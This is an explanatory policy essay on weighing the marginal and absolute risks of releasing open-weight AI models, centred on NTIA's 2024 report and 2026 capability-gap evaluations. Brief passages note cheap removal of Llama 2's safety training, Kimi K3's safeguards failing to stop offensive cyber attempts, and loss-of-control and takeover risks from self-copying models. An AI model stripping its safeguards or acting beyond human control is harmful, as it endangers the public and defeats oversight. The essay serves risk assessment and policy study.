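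In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the attacker, as OpenAI had recommended to NTIA. They trained private versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, assuming an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing. Overall, these versions were less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its High capability level. In biology they performed about as well as the best of the other open-weight models or slightly better. Wallace and colleagues had not given those models the same training, so the real difference was probably smaller.

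The model therefore passed both tests, although OpenAI was judging its own product. The fixed limit again contained a comparison, because High in biology means "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors" that allows them to create known threats.

Wallace and colleagues still wanted developers to consider absolute risk, because a series of open-weight releases could raise risk to dangerous levels without any clear jump. They thought even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued. A model that reached High after an open-weight rival had done so would fail the absolute test but might pass the marginal one.

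Refusal rates cannot establish a model's marginal or absolute risk. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the company's first open-weight model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure describes the model as released, but an attacker can retrain it. Reflection AI separately assessed Beam for biological, chemical and cyber dangers and for loss of control.

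### From expected harm to a decision

Even a large expected harm does not settle whether to oppose a release. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that releasing their weights would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where only well-guarded closed models had such abilities.

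The estimate is very rough. The author estimated that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people and thought that open weights would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. At exactly 0.1 points, that would be 30,000 expected deaths a year. For the total to reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, or the pandemics would have to be deadlier.

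The author valued the harm at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that ordinary economic benefits would match it. But open weights also help researchers outside AI companies study how to keep AI under control, and they make the public more aware of the danger. Since the author put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, even a small reduction in that chance could outweigh the deaths. The author therefore advised people who worry most about takeover not to campaign against these releases, but would not campaign for them either, because the deaths would be a serious harm and the benefit is uncertain.

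MIRI shares the fear of losing control, but expects open weights to put powerful systems in the hands of people who cannot or will not secure them. The post's author agrees about more advanced models, and thinks release will probably do net harm once models can greatly accelerate AI research or copy and sustain themselves without human help. This limit still depends on what a model can do, but the author chose it by weighing harms against benefits, and set it above the point where a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon.

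## How the NTIA report decided

On 30 July 2024, NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the report that the executive order had called for. NTIA chose to assess marginal risks and benefits so that rules would not be stricter for open-weight models than for alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It wrote that commenters "generally agreed" with this approach and cited 17 comments as examples, including those of Meta, GitHub, Microsoft and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, but not MIRI's.

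### The three conditions

NTIA counted a risk or benefit as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. It is greater for open-weight models than for closed models of the same class.
2. It is greater than for other technologies, such as search engines, and for AI models outside the executive order's definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
3. It comes from models whose weights will be released in the future, and it goes beyond what already released weights allow.

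NTIA added the third condition because restrictions work best on unreleased models. It considered this condition most relevant to policies that restrict weights.

In the invented case from earlier, the release adds 3 successful attacks to those possible with a closed model. All 3 count under the first condition, but none count under the third if an equally capable open-weight model is already available. For decisions about restricting weights, NTIA therefore chose the moving baseline, which lets small increases in risk accumulate.

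NTIA added the caveat that marginal analysis does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open-weight model just because "other equally unsafe systems already exist", and said the government should manage the risks of both open and closed models. But NTIA did not turn this caveat into a rule. A regulator who applied the three conditions to a second, equally dangerous model would find no marginal risk, and would need another reason to block it.

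The size cutoff in the second condition also meant that a restriction on dual-use foundation models would have missed some harmful uses. NTIA noted that people make child sexual abuse material and fake intimate images with models well below 10 billion parameters. It discussed these harms anyway, and acknowledged that size is a poor guide to ability. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, although only the older model was large enough to meet the definition.

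### Findings on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

NTIA concluded that no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. In an endnote, it named one possible exception, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. It also stressed that information may not be the main obstacle, since a weapon-maker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

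NTIA stated this finding more firmly than its evidence supported. It relied heavily on the RAND study, which had not detected an effect but could not rule one out. In the same chapter, NTIA wrote that it "remains unclear" how the information from open-weight models compares with what people can get from closed models and search engines. It also said later models might be more dangerous, especially if developers trained them on confidential or carefully selected data, or if the models became much better at multi-step reasoning.

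NTIA found the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear, and thought it probably varied with the type of attack and the attacker's existing skill. It suggested that phishing and other deception might be the most significant near-term risk. Researchers had removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200, and criminals may have used Llama 2 to help them download employees' login details. But attackers could already get capable hacking tools for free, and might not think it worth rebuilding their methods around a language model.

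NTIA wrote little about loss of human control, MIRI's main concern, and called it an "as-yet speculative" risk in an endnote. It recognised that people with the weights can run a model with more permissions than its developer intended. But AI agents of the time could not carry out complex, open-ended tasks on their own, and NTIA wrote that it could not yet discuss the danger in any depth.

### No restrictions for now

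NTIA considered three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring because it concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to show either that restrictions were appropriate in 2024 or that they never would be appropriate. A ban would also have made it harder for researchers and regulators to gather the missing evidence.

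In practice, the even-handed wording favored open release, because developers could go on releasing weights while the evidence remained inconclusive. NTIA also wrote that restrictions on access "should require significant evidence of risk". Its position on the burden of proof was much closer to that of the Stanford signatories than to MIRI's. The main difference between its approach and a purely permissive policy was that NTIA wanted the government to prepare for a change of course.

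### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting

NTIA recommended a continuing three-step cycle but admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to carry it out for many risks.

The first step is to collect evidence. NTIA wanted the government to support research, standardise testing, and encourage audits or, where it had the authority, require them. Some of these audits would cover more advanced closed models, whose abilities are an early sign of what open-weight models will be able to do. The government would also set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights are released. For each risk, it would keep a list of indicators, a threshold for each one and a set of possible responses.

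Officials would then compare the indicators with the thresholds. NTIA wanted them to look beyond a model's parameter count and training compute, and suggested factors such as its training data, number of users and results on particular tasks.

In the last step, NTIA wanted the government to consider intervening once a risk had crossed its thresholds, "such that the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefit". It did not say how large a difference counts as substantial. The possible restrictions ranged from a complete ban on public access to allowing public use only through a hosted service. NTIA mentioned export control law as one possible legal basis, but largely left aside questions of legal authority.

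NTIA expected that downstream measures that did not involve the weights, such as better phishing filters or limits on the sale of dangerous materials, would often reduce risk most effectively.

### The policymaking runway

NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a new capability appearing in leading closed models and appearing in open-weight models. A regulator who sees a dangerous capability in a closed model has roughly that long to decide what to do, because a restriction can be fully effective only if it is in place before an open-weight model has the capability.

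Commenters disagreed about how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. NTIA quoted estimates of about 6 months to a year from the drug-trial company Unlearn.AI and around 1.5 years from the Center for AI Policy. The developer Stability AI reported that open-weight models had taken about 28 months to approach GPT-2, but only about 8 months to rival GPT-3.5. Meta thought no general estimate was possible.

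Most measurements from 2026 are shorter:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long open-weight models took to reach earlier scores of leading closed models. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.
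- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing centre, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had overall abilities similar to those of a closed model from the previous December. In cyber tasks it was similar to one from February, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).
- For a later Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found the longer gap given in the title.
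- CAISI had estimated a gap of about eight months for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

These figures come from different tests, so they do not establish a precise trend. The gap in general ability may also be longer or shorter than the gap in a particular dangerous skill. Still, three to eight months gives a government little time to prepare. The executive order allowed 270 days just for NTIA's consultation and report, almost three times the 93 days that Raschka measured.

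The time available to act also depends on who releases the weights. If a Chinese developer reaches a capability first, a restriction on American developers comes too late to keep that capability out of open-weight models. NTIA foresaw this problem and wrote that restrictions would depend to a significant extent on agreement between countries.

### One cell of the decision table

In an appendix, NTIA showed how the cycle might work for the risk that AI models would enable more people to make a weapon. Evaluators would ask how much specialised knowledge someone needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and how easily that person could get the materials. Each answer corresponds to a row or column of the table below, which lists the responses an agency might consider.

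| Source of materials | Average person | Specialised bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Specialised master's degree | Specialised doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
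| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

"Models" means restricting the weights of certain classes of open-weight models and restricting access to closed models. "Materials" means restricting the sale of specific materials. "Fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models with sensitive data, such as biological data.

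Suppose someone with a specialised master's degree could use a language model to make a weapon, with materials from a specialty supplier that faces no legal restrictions. The table lists "models or materials" as the options for restriction. If the government regulated the supplier heavily, the case would move to the bottom row, where the table lists "nothing", and the weights could stay public. If a better model then enabled a hobbyist to make the weapon, the only response left in that row would be to restrict models.

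This is close to a fixed limit, because the table has no row or column for what rival models can do. A second model that enabled the same people to make the same weapon would fall in the same cell as the first, even though it would add no marginal risk under NTIA's condition about already released weights. The table and the definition of marginal risk can therefore lead to different decisions about the same model.

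The report retains some comparison with other resources, since NTIA wanted experts to consider "the additional assistance that the model provides", which is uplift. The milder responses for people with doctorates may also reflect how much they could do without AI, although NTIA did not explain them. The table was only an illustration, and NTIA left the actual thresholds to specialists and to the agencies responsible for each danger.

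### Evidence that may come too late

NTIA acknowledged a serious difficulty with its approach. Most research on the abilities of these models covered those already released and gave little information about the marginal risk of future ones. Unless research and monitoring improved, evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after "closed or open" models with the same abilities had come out.

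The words "closed or open" matter because if the evidence comes from a closed model, regulators can still act before an open-weight model catches up. NTIA's plan relies on this, so it wanted the government to test leading closed models and track how far open-weight models lag behind them.

But such a test shows what a model can do, while NTIA's rule for intervening requires a judgement about marginal risks and benefits. To estimate the marginal risk, officials would also need to know how many people would misuse the open-weight version, how well defences would work and how much easier it would be to modify the open-weight model than to jailbreak the closed one. NTIA wrote that these risks and benefits would be extremely difficult to quantify even with a perfect forecast of a model's performance. If officials waited to observe actual harm from the open-weight model, they would use up the time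 they had to act, so they would have to accept test results and forecasts as sufficient evidence.

The time between a model's launch and the release of its weights can be short. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published their test results on 23 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared the model with both closed and open-weight rivals, as NTIA's conditions require. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in cyber tasks as of June, reached step 11.

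Kimi K3 was well behind the closed models but ahead of the open-weight models already available. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no active defenders and had a deliberately built route for the attacker. UK AISI and CAISI gave no threshold at which these results would have justified a response, and a US restriction would not have bound the model's Chinese developer.

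### How people read the report

NTIA presented the report as more favourable to open models than its verdict might suggest. In a fact sheet published the same day, NTIA (2024) described its recommendations as supporting the wide availability of powerful models' key components. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy likewise called it "a report supporting open models for AI". Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, emphasised that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions and that the government could monitor risks without them. In its own comment, Public Knowledge had urged NTIA to consider marginal risk, so it already favoured the report's method.

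NTIA's plan only partly answers MIRI's objection to releasing powerful models while evidence is lacking. Testing closed models first may reveal a dangerous ability, but finding none would not by itself meet MIRI's standard. The Johns Hopkins centre had wanted export controls drafted in advance. NTIA kept such controls as an option but did not recommend drafting them in advance.

### Federal policy since 2024

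President Trump revoked the executive order that required the report in January 2025, less than six months after the report came out. His administration still supported open weights in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. In the summer of 2026, policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open-weight models and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

The administration has also exempted open-weight models from its main scheme for checking advanced AI. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily submit their most capable models for government testing before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the scheme would not apply to open-weight models, citing three people familiar with the policy. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, adds in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that these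 models might face review later if their abilities jumped.

Testing the leading closed models fits NTIA's advice because it gives early warning of what open-weight models may soon be able to do. Exempting open-weight models fits that advice less well, since NTIA also wanted some of them tested before release. A review that begins after a jump in ability would help only if officials noticed the jump before the weights were public.

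CAISI does part of the monitoring that NTIA recommended. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. NTIA had expected the institute to test leading models before and after deployment. In 2026 CAISI evaluated a series of Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, and measured the gap between them and American models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published in November, invites comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift ("SI" stands for super intelligence). NIST lists the deadline as 22 February 2027.

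The government knows less about how people use a model once its weights are public. NTIA had listed the number of people and organisations using a model as one of the factors to track. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.
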